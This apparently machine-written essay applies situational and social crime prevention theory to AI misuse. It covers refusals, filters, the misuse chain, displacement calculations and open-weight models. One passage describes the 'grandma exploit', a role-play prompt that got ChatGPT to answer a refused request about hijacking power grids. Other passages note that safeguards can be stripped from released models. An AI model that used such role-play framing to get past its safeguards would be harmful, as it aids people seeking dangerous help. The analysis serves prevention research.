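# Situational and social crime prevention as models for reducing AI misuse

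## Two ways to prevent crime: fewer opportunities or fewer willing offenders

Criminologists sort most crime prevention into two kinds. Situational crime prevention, such as door locks and speed cameras, changes the immediate setting of a specific crime so that the crime takes more effort, carries more risk, brings less reward or is harder to excuse. Social crime prevention, such as parenting classes and mentoring, changes people's motives, skills, relationships or norms so that fewer of them want to offend. Both were developed to address burglary, car theft and violence, but the choice between them also arises with AI misuse, meaning a person's deliberate use of an AI system to commit a crime or cause serious harm to others.

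Situational and social prevention offer different ways to stop a student who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate. Such pictures are a form of synthetic intimate imagery, which means sexual images of real people made or altered with AI without their consent. Situational measures would make the picture harder to get without trying to change what the student wants. The image generator could refuse the request, app stores could drop the apps that produce such pictures, and the school could take its portraits off its public website. Social measures would aim to make him unwilling to create the picture even if he could. They would start with the student and his friends, for example through lessons about consent or by changing the group's reaction so that the picture would lower his standing instead of getting a laugh.

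A school or an AI company can do some of both. But the models differ on what happens when only one approach is used, particularly on whether a student who is refused help gives up or looks for another tool.

### Changing the setting

Ronald Clarke did the most to develop the situational approach and led research on it at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Tilley's textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* (2009) reproduces the definition Clarke settled on in 1997. Under this definition, situational measures aim at "highly specific forms of crime". They manage, design or manipulate the immediate environment, as systematically and permanently as possible, so that many kinds of offender see the crime as harder, riskier, less profitable or less excusable.

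Tilley gives the example of a clothes shop whose manager wants to reduce the theft of expensive garments by the armful, a narrower aim than reducing crime or even shoplifting. If the clothes hang with their hooks facing in alternate directions, a thief cannot sweep up a rack in one movement. Dye tags spoil any garment that leaves the shop with its tag still on. Theft remains possible, but it takes longer, which makes the thief easier to catch.

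These measures rest on the rational choice perspective, a view of the offender that Clarke and Derek Cornish developed in the 1980s. Cornish and Clarke assume only that people act with some purpose, take some account of effort, risk and reward, and could have done otherwise. Tilley calls this a "very weak" version of rational choice. The theory does not try to explain what people want (money, thrills, sex), which it treats as a matter of taste. A short official summary, the College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* (2022), makes offenders sound more calculating than the theory requires, because it describes people who choose crimes and methods to maximise reward and minimise risk.

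Suppose a person offends when the expected reward outweighs the expected effort and risk. Because people value the reward differently, a measure that slightly increases the effort or risk will stop only those for whom the crime was barely worth it. On this view, a partial effect is normal, and a lock may still be useful even if half of all thieves can defeat it.

Offenders respond to the effort and risks they perceive. Gloria Laycock studied a property-marking scheme in three South Wales villages and credited the fall in burglary to the publicity, since the marks themselves had not raised the real risk to burglars. By 1997 Clarke had reworded his headings to refer to "perceived" effort and risks and "anticipated" rewards.

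Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, distinguish the decision to become involved in a type of crime, which grows out of a person's needs, habits and way of life, from the decision to commit a particular crime, such as stealing a certain car on a certain evening. Situational prevention focuses on the particular crime and takes the offender's readiness as given. Cornish also broke crimes down into sequences of steps called "crime scripts". His script for stealing a car to drive it fast for fun has nine steps, from gathering tools to leaving the car park, and any of them can fail, for example if the driver comes back early or the engine will not start.

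In 1979, Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed a companion idea in the United States, routine activity theory. It holds that a predatory crime needs three things to meet in one place at one time: a likely offender, a suitable target and no capable guardian. The theory is useful for explaining trends, though Tilley concedes that it can look like a truism. After the Second World War, Western households acquired more portable, valuable goods, and more homes stood empty during the day as women took paid jobs. Burglary could rise in those conditions even if nobody had become more inclined to steal. Guardians include people other than police officers, and even objects. The College of Policing counts locks, and Tilley notes that dummy cameras have sometimes worked as well as real ones.

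Later writers added two conditions for a crime. The first is the absence of an "intimate handler", someone, such as a disapproving mother, in front of whom the offender would be ashamed to act. The second is that the offender has the means to commit the crime. Paul Ekblom and Tilley argued that taking away the means works differently from changing the offender's mind. A householder who locks up a ladder limits what a burglar can do without changing how he judges the risk. This second condition is directly relevant to AI misuse because an AI system can give a person a skill he lacks.

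Cornish and Clarke's catalogue of 25 situational techniques, a regular item in police problem-solving manuals, has five heads.

| Head | What changes for the offender | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | The crime takes more work, skill or equipment | Steering column locks |
| Increase the risks | Someone is more likely to notice or identify him | Red light cameras |
| Reduce the rewards | The proceeds are worth less | Ink tags on clothes |
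| Reduce provocations | The setting produces less anger or pressure | Separate enclosures for rival football fans |
| Remove excuses | It is harder to pretend that the act is allowed or harmless | Roadside boards that show drivers their speed |

The catalogue began with twelve techniques grouped under effort, risk and reward. The psychologist Richard Wortley then argued that settings not only offer opportunities but can also prompt, pressure, permit and provoke people who arrived with no plan to offend. Cornish and Clarke accepted part of this argument and added provocations to the catalogue. As a result, it now includes techniques that act on feelings and conscience, which are hard to separate from social prevention. *Modes of Prevention* (2026), from the British think tank the Police Foundation, points out that some of the techniques already are social prevention. An advertising campaign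 against peer pressure, for example, influences people long before they reach the scene of a crime.

### Changing people and their surroundings

Social prevention has two branches, and the standard definitions of both come from Tonry and Farrington (1995), in *Strategic Approaches to Crime Prevention*. Developmental prevention aims to stop criminal potential from forming in individuals. It targets risk factors, which are childhood circumstances that predict later offending, and protective factors, which make offending less likely. A teaching guide from the United Nations crime office (UNODC), *Detailed explanation of Tonry and Farrington's typology*, describes the approach as early intervention, which in practice means helping parents raise their children, improving children's health and school performance, and reducing abuse. The same risk factors predict many problems besides crime, so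 a programme can be worth its cost even if its effect on offending is small.

Programmes that try to keep children from becoming offenders are hard to time. Tonry and Farrington observe that a programme that starts very early must choose children when risk factors are still poor predictors, while one that starts late has to change habits that have already formed. It also takes fifteen to twenty years to find out whether home visits during pregnancy reduce crime.

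Community prevention starts from the observation that a neighbourhood's crime rate sometimes persists while its residents come and go, which suggests that something about the place shapes how people there behave. In the first half of the twentieth century, Clifford Shaw and Henry McKay applied this idea in the Chicago Area Project, which organised residents on the city's South Side. Later programmes have used recreation and sport to influence peer groups, and have also tried to influence local institutions and what residents tolerate from one another. Tonry and Farrington, who admit that their scheme is "by no means watertight", also class neighbourhood watch and building design as community prevention, although many criminologists would call both situational.

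Their definition refers to residential communities. An online forum whose members trade synthetic images also has norms and a changing membership, but it has no residents' association or youth worker, so methods devised for neighbourhoods may not work there.

Effective situational measures also work immediately, while social prevention takes years. Tonry and Farrington note that politicians are easier to persuade with immediate results than with a reduction in crime ten or twenty years away. With AI, the difference in pace can favour either approach. A child who enters a developmental programme now will grow up to use systems that nobody can yet describe. However, a block built into one image generator protects nobody once users have moved to the next, whereas a moral reluctance to make the blocked images does not depend on the tool.

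### Where punishment fits

Deterrence means discouraging an act through the expected certainty, speed and severity of punishment. Tonry and Farrington place it under law enforcement and criminal justice, which they list as a category separate from developmental, community and situational prevention.

Legal punishment overlaps with the situational techniques that increase an offender's risk. A thief fears a camera or a guard largely because someone may then call the police, and a thief who expects nothing to happen after being caught has little reason to fear the guard. The Police Foundation argues that most techniques for increasing risk draw on legal punishment in this way, and asks how much the courts can deteriorate before the techniques stop working.

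There are still good reasons to treat deterrence separately. A criminal penalty applies to a type of conduct wherever it occurs, whereas situational prevention, as Clarke defines it, changes a particular setting. A shop can make theft more likely to be noticed, but only legislatures and courts can decide the punishment. The criminal justice system also prevents crime in ways that don't rely on threats, such as confining or rehabilitating offenders. Criminal law may also teach people what is wrong, which the Norwegian lawyer Johannes Andenaes called a "moral-educative" effect and which fits better with social prevention. Tonry and Farrington had a practical reason as well. They judged that the punishment governments already use has modest effects, and they wanted to know what else might work.

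A new criminal offence does not change what the student can do with the image generator. It can deter him only if he has heard of it and thinks that someone might trace the picture to him. It might also change his norms by persuading him that the act is worse than he had thought.

### Whether opportunity causes crime or only steers it

For decades, most criminologists thought the situational approach shallow. Edwin Sutherland, a founder of American criminology, wrote in 1947 that providing an opportunity was perhaps the least important way a situation affects crime, though he later softened this view in a paper he never published. When Clarke and his colleagues published *Crime as Opportunity* in 1976, one reviewer likened the idea to "playing with one's toes". Clarke (2012) recalls that critics accused them of ignoring root causes such as relative deprivation and maternal neglect. Weisburd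 (1997) found in *Reorienting Crime Prevention Research and Policy* that many experts still treated situational measures as a stopgap until researchers understood why people become criminals.

Critics of situational prevention argue that blocking an opportunity moves crime without removing it. This follows if motive determines whether a person offends and opportunity determines only when and where. The shift is called displacement, and it can be to another place, time, target, method, tool or offender, or to a different type of crime. But if opportunity is itself one of the causes of crime, blocking it should reduce the total.

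The 1976 book had evidence both that reducing opportunities prevents crime and that it displaces crime to other targets. England made steering column locks compulsory on new cars in 1971. In the book's London figures, thefts of new cars fell from 192 in 1969 to 47 in 1973, but thefts of older cars rose from 725 to 871, so the total barely changed, from 917 to 918. Germany required the locks on old cars as well as new ones, and car theft there dropped at once and stayed down. This suggests that thieves switched to older cars when those were still easy to steal, and that many stopped when they had no easy substitute. Open-weight models give people who want to misuse AI a similar substitute, because anyone can download, run and alter them outside the developer's control.

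The defenders' most striking evidence comes from suicide. Between 1958 and 1977, the gas that British homes used for heating and cooking gradually lost its carbon monoxide. Domestic gas went from accounting for half of all suicides in England and Wales to almost none, and the total number of suicides fell by 35%. Clarke and Pat Mayhew reasoned that if removing one convenient method could prevent even suicides, it should also prevent crimes, which are less deeply motivated. The data are strong evidence that opportunity affects whether people act, and not just how. The inference from suicide to crime is weaker, because a suicidal crisis may pass before the person finds another method, while a thief who fails can try again the next day.

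Some defenders of situational prevention go further and argue that opportunity creates motives. *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, Felson and Clarke's 1998 report for the Home Office, drew on an experiment from the 1920s in which researchers gave schoolchildren the chance to cheat in tests, lie about it and steal small items, and large numbers did. On this account, an app that undresses people in photographs serves those who already want such pictures and also gives others the idea. Clarke acknowledges that he and Felson "simply decided to assert" that opportunity is a cause, without settling what a cause is.

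Both camps now accept that crime requires a motive and an opportunity. The remaining question is how much each contributes, and the answer can differ for each crime. Weisburd reports broad agreement that displacement is seldom total. It is also not always harmful, since a thwarted shoplifter may turn to armed robbery but may also go and play basketball. A measure can even reduce crime beyond the places or targets it covers, an effect called diffusion of benefits. After the University of Surrey put cameras over three of its car parks, crime also fell in a nearby one that the cameras did not cover.

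Tilley distinguishes both effects from adaptation, the slower process by which offenders learn to beat a measure. Ekblom has described this process as an evolutionary "arms race". Car thieves eventually learned to beat steering column locks, but engine immobilisers have given them more trouble.

### Casual, provoked and determined offenders

Expected displacement depends on who is offending. Cornish and Clarke describe three ideal types of offender, and the two models differ most in their predictions for each type.

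The determined offender, whom Cornish and Clarke call the "anti-social predator", has already decided to commit a crime when he arrives. He has few scruples and chooses settings that are useful to him. Cornish and Clarke think that only greater effort, higher risk or lower reward has much chance of stopping him, and they call the attempt to reduce his motivation a "black hole". Supporters of developmental prevention, who also expect him to be difficult, would answer that someone should have intervened fifteen years earlier. Tonry and Farrington mention the common suggestion that situational measures work better on opportunists than on committed offenders. This is compatible with Cornish and Clarke's view, because a committed offender may respond only to obstacles and still get round many of them.

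Casual offenders, whom Cornish and Clarke call "mundane", are mostly law-abiding people who drive home drunk or pad their expenses. They have consciences and something to lose, so they need an excuse to offend. Their readiness to offend is provisional, and a reminder at the right moment can undo it. The same is true of beginners. Under both models, prevention should work on these groups. A situational planner would add friction, meaning a little effort or delay before an act, such as a login or a warning. A social planner would try to make the excuse unbelievable to the person's friends. When a warning message works, it is hard to tell which model explains the result, because the message is part of the setting but affects the conscience.

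Provoked offenders react to an insult, a threat or pressure from others. Wortley thought a situation could supply the whole motive for a crime. Cornish and Clarke doubt this, except in extreme cases such as a threat to life, or in places like prisons where the provocation is constant and nobody can leave. Elsewhere, they argue, provocation mostly triggers people who were already inclined to offend. A situational planner would remove the provocation, while a social programme would teach the person to handle anger.

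A student who thinks it is a joke, a man furious with a former girlfriend, and an extortionist who makes such images for money could all produce the same fake picture. A warning on the screen might be enough to stop the student, but it would hardly deter the extortionist, who will compare tools and pay for one that works. Cornish and Clarke stress that their types of offender are crude. One person's readiness to offend changes over time, and predators commit petty offences too. To set a policy for AI misuse, policymakers would also need to know how many misusers are casual and how much of the harm the determined ones do, and they cannot get either figure from criminological theory.

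### A current attempt to join the two

The Police Foundation's framework, published in June 2026, sets out four complementary ways to prevent crime. One is to make crime harder by limiting access to targets, tools, information and skills. Another is to strengthen legal deterrence through visible policing, surveillance and less anonymity. The other two are social. One is to make people less inclined to offend, for instance through therapy and skills training, and the other is to promote social connection through mentoring, sport and fair treatment by the authorities.

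The Foundation gives two reasons for going beyond the situational model. First, many of the crimes that now worry the police, such as stalking, grooming and long-running online fraud, are courses of conduct with no single moment or place at which to intervene. Second, it thinks motivation is less of a "black hole" than it seemed in 2003, because evaluations of mentoring, parenting programmes and social skills training have since had encouraging results.

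The most useful change for AI misuse may be in the mode about difficulty. Cornish and Clarke wrote mainly about effort, which an offender may decide is worth making. The Foundation adds measures that put a crime beyond a person's ability, such as cutting off the ready-made ransomware kits that let unskilled people commit sophisticated cybercrimes. An AI system that writes the malware or draws the picture makes up for the same lack of skill. The framework does not rank its four modes, and the evaluations it cites mostly concern single measures, so it does not estimate what a combination would achieve.

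## Which AI misuse measures belong to which model

Most measures AI developers now take against misuse are situational. *Preventing AI Misuse*, a guide from the research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists the usual techniques: training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, keeping harmful material out of the training data, and restricting users whose activity looks suspicious. Social measures, such as education and community norms, depend more on schools and users than on developers.

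The table below matches nine measures to Cornish and Clarke's techniques, using the names in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's chart *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*. The mechanism column sorts the measures by how each one should influence the offender, as Ekblom and Hirschfield (2014) did in *Developing an alternative formulation of SCP principles*. The entries in the offender column are predictions from theory.

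| Measure | Mechanism | Matching technique | Offender it could plausibly affect | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals and filters | The system withholds help | Control tools | Casual and unskilled users; determined ones until they find a bypass | Situational |
| Removal of training data | The system never learns the harmful skill well | Control tools | Anyone who cannot retrain a model | Situational |
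| Restricted access and identity checks | The provider turns some people away and can trace the rest | Control access; reduce anonymity | People who need that particular system or fear exposure | Situational |
| Payment or login | Adds effort and leaves a record | Control access; reduce anonymity | Impulsive users, hardly anyone who offends for profit | Situational |
| Warnings | Interrupt the act and spoil the excuse | Post instructions; alert conscience | Casual users and beginners | Both |
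| Monitoring and account bans | Raise the risk of notice and end access | Strengthen formal surveillance; utilise place managers | Repeat offenders, and users with an account worth keeping | Situational |
| Criminal law | Threatens punishment and marks the act as wrong | None of its own; backs up techniques that raise risk | People whom the police can identify and who have something to lose | Deterrence, partly social |
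| User education | Teaches consent, harm and the law | Set rules; neutralise peer pressure | Young people and beginners | Mainly social |
| Norms of developers and users | Peers withhold approval, code or advice | Neutralise peer pressure; discourage imitation | Members who care about their standing; newcomers who need help | Both |

Refusals are a way of controlling tools, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing illustrates with "smart" guns and limits on selling spray paint to juveniles. A shopkeeper can enforce the spray paint limit by checking a customer's age, but an AI system has to judge the request itself, which a fraudster can split into several questions that each look harmless. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with requests split this way.

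Removing material from a model's training data is harder to undo than adding a safety filter. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, note that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. For version 2.0, the developers removed sexual and similar material from the training data, which made the model worse at producing it. Someone with the skill and the images can train the ability back in, but a student who wants a fake nude of a classmate probably can't.

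Requiring payment may deter people more by creating a record than by costing them money. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a survey of tools that undress people in photographs, found that most offer some free use and that an image can cost as little as $1. That price would deter few people, although some might not want their name on the transaction. But many of the sites that display familiar payment logos route the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries, where banks can't see it.

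Account bans also depend on identifying users. The newsletter essay *Challenges for AI Misuse Prevention* points out that a banned user can open a new account unless the provider ties accounts to real people. Without that link, a ban mostly affects users who would lose something with the account, such as saved work or a paid subscription.

### Measures that fit both models

Whether a measure is situational or social can depend on whose behaviour it affects. Suppose AI researchers agree not to publish working methods for getting round safeguards. This is a social measure with respect to the researchers, because it is a norm that their colleagues' opinion keeps in force. It is also a situational measure against would-be offenders, because it withholds instructions they could use, a technique that Cornish and Clarke's catalogue lists as "Censor details of modus operandi".

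Which model an educational measure belongs to depends on when people receive it. A message about consent is social prevention in a school lesson, and is also situational prevention if it appears on screen as a student uploads a photograph.

Criminal law can apply to the AI provider as well as the offender. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* proposes an offence of failing to prevent harm from a company's AI systems. It cites British law, under which a company commits an offence if it fails to prevent bribery, tax evasion or fraud by people acting for it, unless it had reasonable procedures in place. Such a law would use punishment to change the company's motives, and the company would then reduce the offender's opportunities. In a civil example from Anderljung and Hazell, American law caps cardholders' losses from credit card fraud at $50, which gives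 banks a reason to invest in security.

Laws aimed at the offender often cover only part of the conduct. *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes* (Fiorinelli and Zucca, 2025) examines an Italian bill that proposed one to five years in prison for anyone who causes unjust harm by spreading deceptive AI-altered images, video or voices without the consent of the person depicted. The bill as worded would not cover a student who made such an image but showed it to nobody. Fiorinelli and Zucca worry that a vague word like "harm" could restrict legitimate expression. They compare criminal law with compulsory risk management by AI providers and with voluntary self-regulation, and conclude that the three can support one another.

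### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell instead sort the same measures by when they take effect. Their "misuse chain" has three stages. An offender first needs the capability, meaning an AI system and whatever else the act requires. The misuse then causes harm in some way, for instance when people see an image. Afterwards, others can respond to the offender and the victim.

*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell's shorter version of the paper, applies the chain to sexual deepfakes. At the capability stage, a company can block its image generator from producing sexual imagery and decline to release the model for download. To mitigate harm, platforms can identify the pictures and stop people from sharing them. The response might be to revoke the offender's access and prosecute him.

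Early measures tend to cost more in lost legitimate use. A model that refuses every request involving violence will not help plan an assault, but neither will it help a novelist or a historian. Anderljung and Hazell call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and express it as the product of two ratios:

**Value ratio** = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

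**Targetedness ratio** = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use)

The product is the harm prevented for each unit of legitimate value lost, so a measure is worthwhile above 1 if it costs nothing to run. (In one passage the paper defines the targetedness ratio the other way up, but its formula and its argument both treat a higher number as better.)

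In an invented example, there is one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses, and each misuse does 100 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The value ratio is then 0.1. A filter that stops 90% of misuses and 3% of legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 30, so the product of the two ratios is 3. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI detector that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. A misuse filter with the same accuracy would have a product of about 0.29 and would destroy more value than it saved.

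They therefore prefer later measures where these are enough, because more is known by then. Someone asking how best to hack a certain network might be a thief or the person who protects it, and the developer usually cannot tell which. It is much easier to tell once someone has used the answer. Restricting capabilities makes more sense when the potential harm is great, when later measures do not work well enough, or when the restriction can be precise. Some early measures also make later ones work better while placing almost no burden on honest users. For example, an invisible watermark helps a platform find an image and can help the police trace its maker, although it does not block anything itself.

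Like situational prevention, this approach takes the offender's motive as given, looks for a step at which to interrupt him, and favours narrow measures over general ones. Much of the mitigation stage is also situational, since taking down a humiliating picture, like cleaning off graffiti, denies the offender the benefit of the act.

They differ on how early to act. Supporters of situational prevention distrust measures that come after the crime. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) argues that the justice system cannot be the main answer because it loses offenders at every step between the report of a crime and rehabilitation. Anderljung and Hazell reply, in effect, that restrictions on a general-purpose tool also block honest people. An ink tag in a clothes shop hardly bothers paying customers,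 which may be why classic writers on situational prevention could worry less about this problem.

Synthetic intimate imagery meets at least two of Anderljung and Hazell's conditions for acting early. An app made to undress strangers has almost no legitimate value, and they name one, DeepNude, as something that should not exist. Later measures also come too late to prevent some of the harm. US regulators have been able to enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act's requirements on certain platforms since 19 May 2026, but classmates may have seen a picture before anyone removes it. Applied Social Media Lab's *Mapping the Burden* (2026) accordingly calls for coordinated detection and removal, along with measures to limit both the demand for such images and their creation.

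For fraudulent email, screening incoming mail makes more sense than putting a filter on the model. A message that tricks an employee into giving up a password can look just like marketing, so a filter on the model would also catch a lot of honest writing.

The misuse chain has no stage for social prevention because it begins when somebody already wants to do harm. Where Anderljung and Hazell discuss education, they mean media literacy for the people who see the content. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), with Anderljung as a co-author, consider a wider range of mitigations. They treat society's adaptation to AI as a complement to limits on capability, and point out that pedestrian deaths and injuries and the number of smokers both rose and then fell as society adjusted, which took decades in both cases.

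### Published attempts to apply situational prevention to AI

In 2020, researchers at the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London asked experts from universities, business, the police and government to rank 20 crimes that AI could assist. *AI enabled future crime* (Greatrix, 2020) reports that fake audio and video came top. Shane Johnson, also of the centre, argues in *Identifying and preventing future forms of crimes using situational crime prevention* (2024) that researchers, police and governments have only reacted to new kinds of offending, and that they could use forecasting to find opportunities for crime sooner.

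The hurry is to prevent what Johnson and his colleague Kate Bowers call a "crime harvest", when offenders exploit a weakness in a new product before anyone has fixed it. Legislators move more slowly than offenders, so in *Facing the Future of Crime* Bowers and Johnson want security rules ready before a product launches. Britain legislated in 2023 to make devices such as smart doorbells "secure by design", after people had already installed them. Bowers and Johnson expect offenders to find ways round the safeguards on generative AI. They propose questions for judging any new technology, including how soon it will become obsolete and how it might backfire, but warn that there will rarely be hard data to answer them.

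The most detailed application concerns cheating at university, which is rarely a crime. Birks and Clare (2023), in *Linking artificial intelligence facilitated academic misconduct to existing prevention frameworks*, proposed measures under each of the five categories of situational prevention. To raise the risk of being caught, a university could compare each student's supervised and unsupervised marks and question in person anyone with a large gap. It could pick good essays at random for the same treatment, or let students report one another. It could also keep every essay and run better detectors over the collection years later, as the Olympic authorities do with athletes' stored samples. A positive result would start an inquiry but prove nothing by itself. That limit is sensible because detectors make mistakes, and one apparently attributed the US Constitution to a language model.

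Birks and Clare also propose measures to reduce provocations and remove excuses. Practice examples and better teaching would reduce the stress that leads some students to cheat, while clear rules and a signed declaration would make it harder for them to pretend they didn't know the rules. Birks and Clare had not tested any of these measures with AI and call for others to do so.

Almost all of these measures change the assessment, which the university controls, rather than the chatbot, and they work whichever chatbot the student used. A student who must explain an essay to an examiner gains little by switching from a chatbot that refuses to write it to one that will. Similarly, banks can check unusual transfers and schools can restrict access to pupils' portraits, which protects the target of the crime even if they have no influence over the tool.

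Other attempts provide less evidence than their titles suggest. The preprint *Deepfake Detection in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* describes an empirical test of situational techniques, but it tests software for making and detecting deepfakes, and detection accuracy does not measure whether anyone was deterred. In *Utilizing cyberplace managers to prevent and control cybercrimes*, 213 cybersecurity professionals read short descriptions of organisations and rated those that assigned people like themselves to prevention as more effective. According to the project description of *Using Situational Crime Prevention (SCP)-C3 Cycle and Common Inventory of Cybersecurity Controls*, situational prevention has had limited use even against ordinary cybercrime, and nobody has matched standard security controls to its techniques.

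### A provider as the manager of a place

To apply situational prevention to AI, one has to decide what counts as a "place". Ife and colleagues define a "cyberplace" by its location, state and function, so a website or software could count. A physical place usually has a manager, such as a landlord or bar owner. Eck, an American criminologist, developed the idea of place managers in the early 1990s while studying places where people sold drugs. A presentation from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, lists four tasks for these managers: organising the space, regulating conduct, controlling access and acquiring resources. ICMA, an association of local government managers, considers place managers the most powerful people in crime prevention because property law lets them change the place itself.

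A company that runs a model on its own servers designs the system, writes the rules of use, opens and closes accounts, and earns the money that pays for safeguards. In some ways it has more control than a landlord, since it can examine requests automatically and fix a weakness for every user at once.

Most of the difficulties start once the offender leaves that company's servers. A burglar who finds a strong lock has to walk to another house, where he may meet a dog or a neighbour and may not know the streets as well. But someone refused by one image generator can open another in a new tab. Software is also easy to copy, so a developer whose app is removed from an app store can offer the same program under another name.

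Offenders can also easily share ways to bypass an AI system's safeguards. Car thieves taught each other to beat steering locks, but each learner needed practice and tools, whereas an AI bypass may be a paragraph of text. Fiorinelli and Zucca describe the "grandma exploit", in which users asked ChatGPT to play a dead grandmother who used to tell bedtime stories about hijacking power grids. In their 2024 test, ChatGPT refused the direct request but then answered in character. Anyone could reuse the prompt until the provider blocked it.

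Open-weight models leave no provider to oversee their use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that once a developer has released such a model, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards by further training. A person who misuses one on his own computer is both manager and offender. In a report covered by ITPro's *Law enforcement needs to fight fire with fire on AI threats*, the Alan Turing Institute warned that criminals are already exploiting new open-weight systems with fewer safeguards.

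Other open-weight models run on computers whose owners are in charge of them, much as landlords are in charge of buildings, but may not be paying attention. Two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, spent 293 days studying publicly reachable computers running open-source language models (Reuters, in Carrier Management, 2026). They found thousands of deployments outside the protections of the large AI platforms, and warned that criminals could take over such machines to write spam or phishing messages.

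Companies that lead users to a tool can also act as managers. ISD counted more than 5.7 million visits from mainstream social media to sites and apps with undressing tools, including 1.82 million from YouTube and 1.3 million from X. Those companies could remove the links even though they don't run the tools. App stores can also make the tools harder to find. In March 2026, ISD still found undressing apps in both major stores using common search terms, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. A curious fifteen-year-old may not know where else to look, though a determined user will.

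### How switching changes the result

A simple calculation can show how much these substitutes matter. Let *b* be the share of misuse that a safeguard blocks, *d* the share of blocked users who switch to another tool, and *e* the effectiveness of that tool compared with the original. Then

**net reduction = *b*(1 − *d* × *e*)**

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90% of misuse, and half of the blocked users switch to a substitute that is 60% as effective. Switching restores 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the blocked misuse, so the net reduction is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. In the next table, the blocked share *b* stays at 0.9, while the switching rate and the substitute's effectiveness vary.

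| Effectiveness of the substitute (*e*) | 20% switch | 50% switch | 80% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86% | 81% | 76% |
| 0.6 | 79% | 63% | 47% |
| 1.0 | 72% | 45% | 18% |

If the substitute becomes as good as the original and nothing else changes, the reduction falls from 63% to 45%. But better substitutes should also lead more people to switch. If 80% do, the reduction falls to 18%, and a perfect safeguard would raise it only to 20%. When that many people switch, a developer gains little from a stricter filter, and making the substitute harder to find or less useful would help more.

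Refusals can even increase misuse, because blocked users may switch to a specialist undressing app that works better than the general image generator that refused them. If 90% of blocked users switched to a tool 1.2 times as effective, misuse would rise by 8%.

An average also doesn't show which users give up. Suppose casual users commit 80% of the misuse but cause only 20% of the harm, and determined users account for the rest. A fifth of the casual users switch to a tool 60% as effective, while 95% of the determined users switch to one 90% as effective. With the same 90% block, the amount of misuse falls by 66%, but the harm falls by only 26%. A company that counted incidents would report a success, while a police force that dealt mainly with extortion might see little change.

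The formula omits some effects that would favour safeguards. Some people never attempt misuse because they have heard that the system refuses, and others never get the idea because no app suggests it to them. It also leaves out that offenders learn and *b* falls over time. Anderljung and Hazell's trade-off needs the same correction for switching, because a filter prevents less misuse if blocked offenders go elsewhere, and it hinders legitimate work less if blocked novelists go elsewhere too.

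### States and organised groups

Switching matters most with states, because a capable state can build its own model or adapt an open-weight one. A state may also regard what others call misuse, such as surveillance of a minority, as lawful policy, so warnings that appeal to conscience would not deter it. Parenting classes and mentoring would not work either. Changing a government's motivation would require changing what it expects to gain, through sanctions or through treaties in which each side gives up a capability because its rivals do too. Norms between states also exist, but they are weak where the stakes are high. Anderljung and Hazell note that some governments have issued declarations on the responsible military use of AI, while negotiations to constrain autonomous weapons have largely stalled.

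Governments have often turned to controlling capability. The United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, partly, according to Anderljung and Hazell, because it could not intervene later by removing a Chinese surveillance system or prosecuting the officials who run it. Treaties on chemical and biological weapons combine the situational and social models, because they restrict materials and also commit states to regard the weapons as illegitimate.

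Organised criminals are easier to influence than states, since most of them want money. Fiorinelli and Zucca describe a market in which selling hacking tools is often safer and more profitable than using them. Reducing that profit is situational prevention. Social prevention would have to work on individuals, mainly the young people with technical skills whom criminal groups might recruit. But Fiorinelli and Zucca expect generative AI to let one person with little expertise do what used to take a group. If groups need fewer recruits, a programme that persuades some people not to join will do less to weaken them.

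## Evaluations of opportunity reduction against conventional crime

Researchers have tested situational measures against car theft, burglary and street crime since the 1970s, and most evaluations report success. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Situational Crime Prevention* (2017), a summary for policymakers, cites a count of 206 evaluations, of which 154 concluded that the measure worked. However, an evaluation can overstate a measure's effect if crime fell for other reasons or moved elsewhere, and the best studies account for both possibilities.

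### Engine immobilisers

The most convincing study of a physical measure concerns the engine immobiliser, an electronic device that stops a car from starting without its key. Before immobilisers, thieves commonly hot-wired cars. The European Union required the device in all new cars from October 1998, and manufacturers added it to different models between 1995 and 1998.

In *The Engine Immobilizer*, Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) used the rule requiring immobilizers in new cars as a quasi-experiment, a study that compares treated and untreated groups or periods without random assignment. They followed thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. Because the rule depended on when a car was built, not how much thieves wanted it, older cars of the same model made a fair comparison. They also adjusted for a car's age and the general trend in car theft.

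Their 2013 version reports that the theft rate was 72% lower for cars with the device and 26% higher for older cars once thieves had a choice, a net fall of 46%. These figures are coefficients from a model of the logarithm of the theft rate, so they must be converted to give true percentages. A coefficient of −0.72 means a fall of 1 − e^(−0.72), or 51%. Converted in the same way, the risk to older cars rose by 30%, and the risk to cars with the device was 37% below its level before immobilisers became standard. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016), gives a net fall of 40%.

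The net figure best describes the effect once nearly every car has an immobiliser. Until then, thieves can turn to the cars that lack one. If the risk falls by 37% for protected cars and rises by 30% for the others, and the two groups are otherwise equally attractive to thieves, total thefts fall below their original level only when more than about 45% of cars have the device. That threshold is rough because the estimate for older cars is imprecise.

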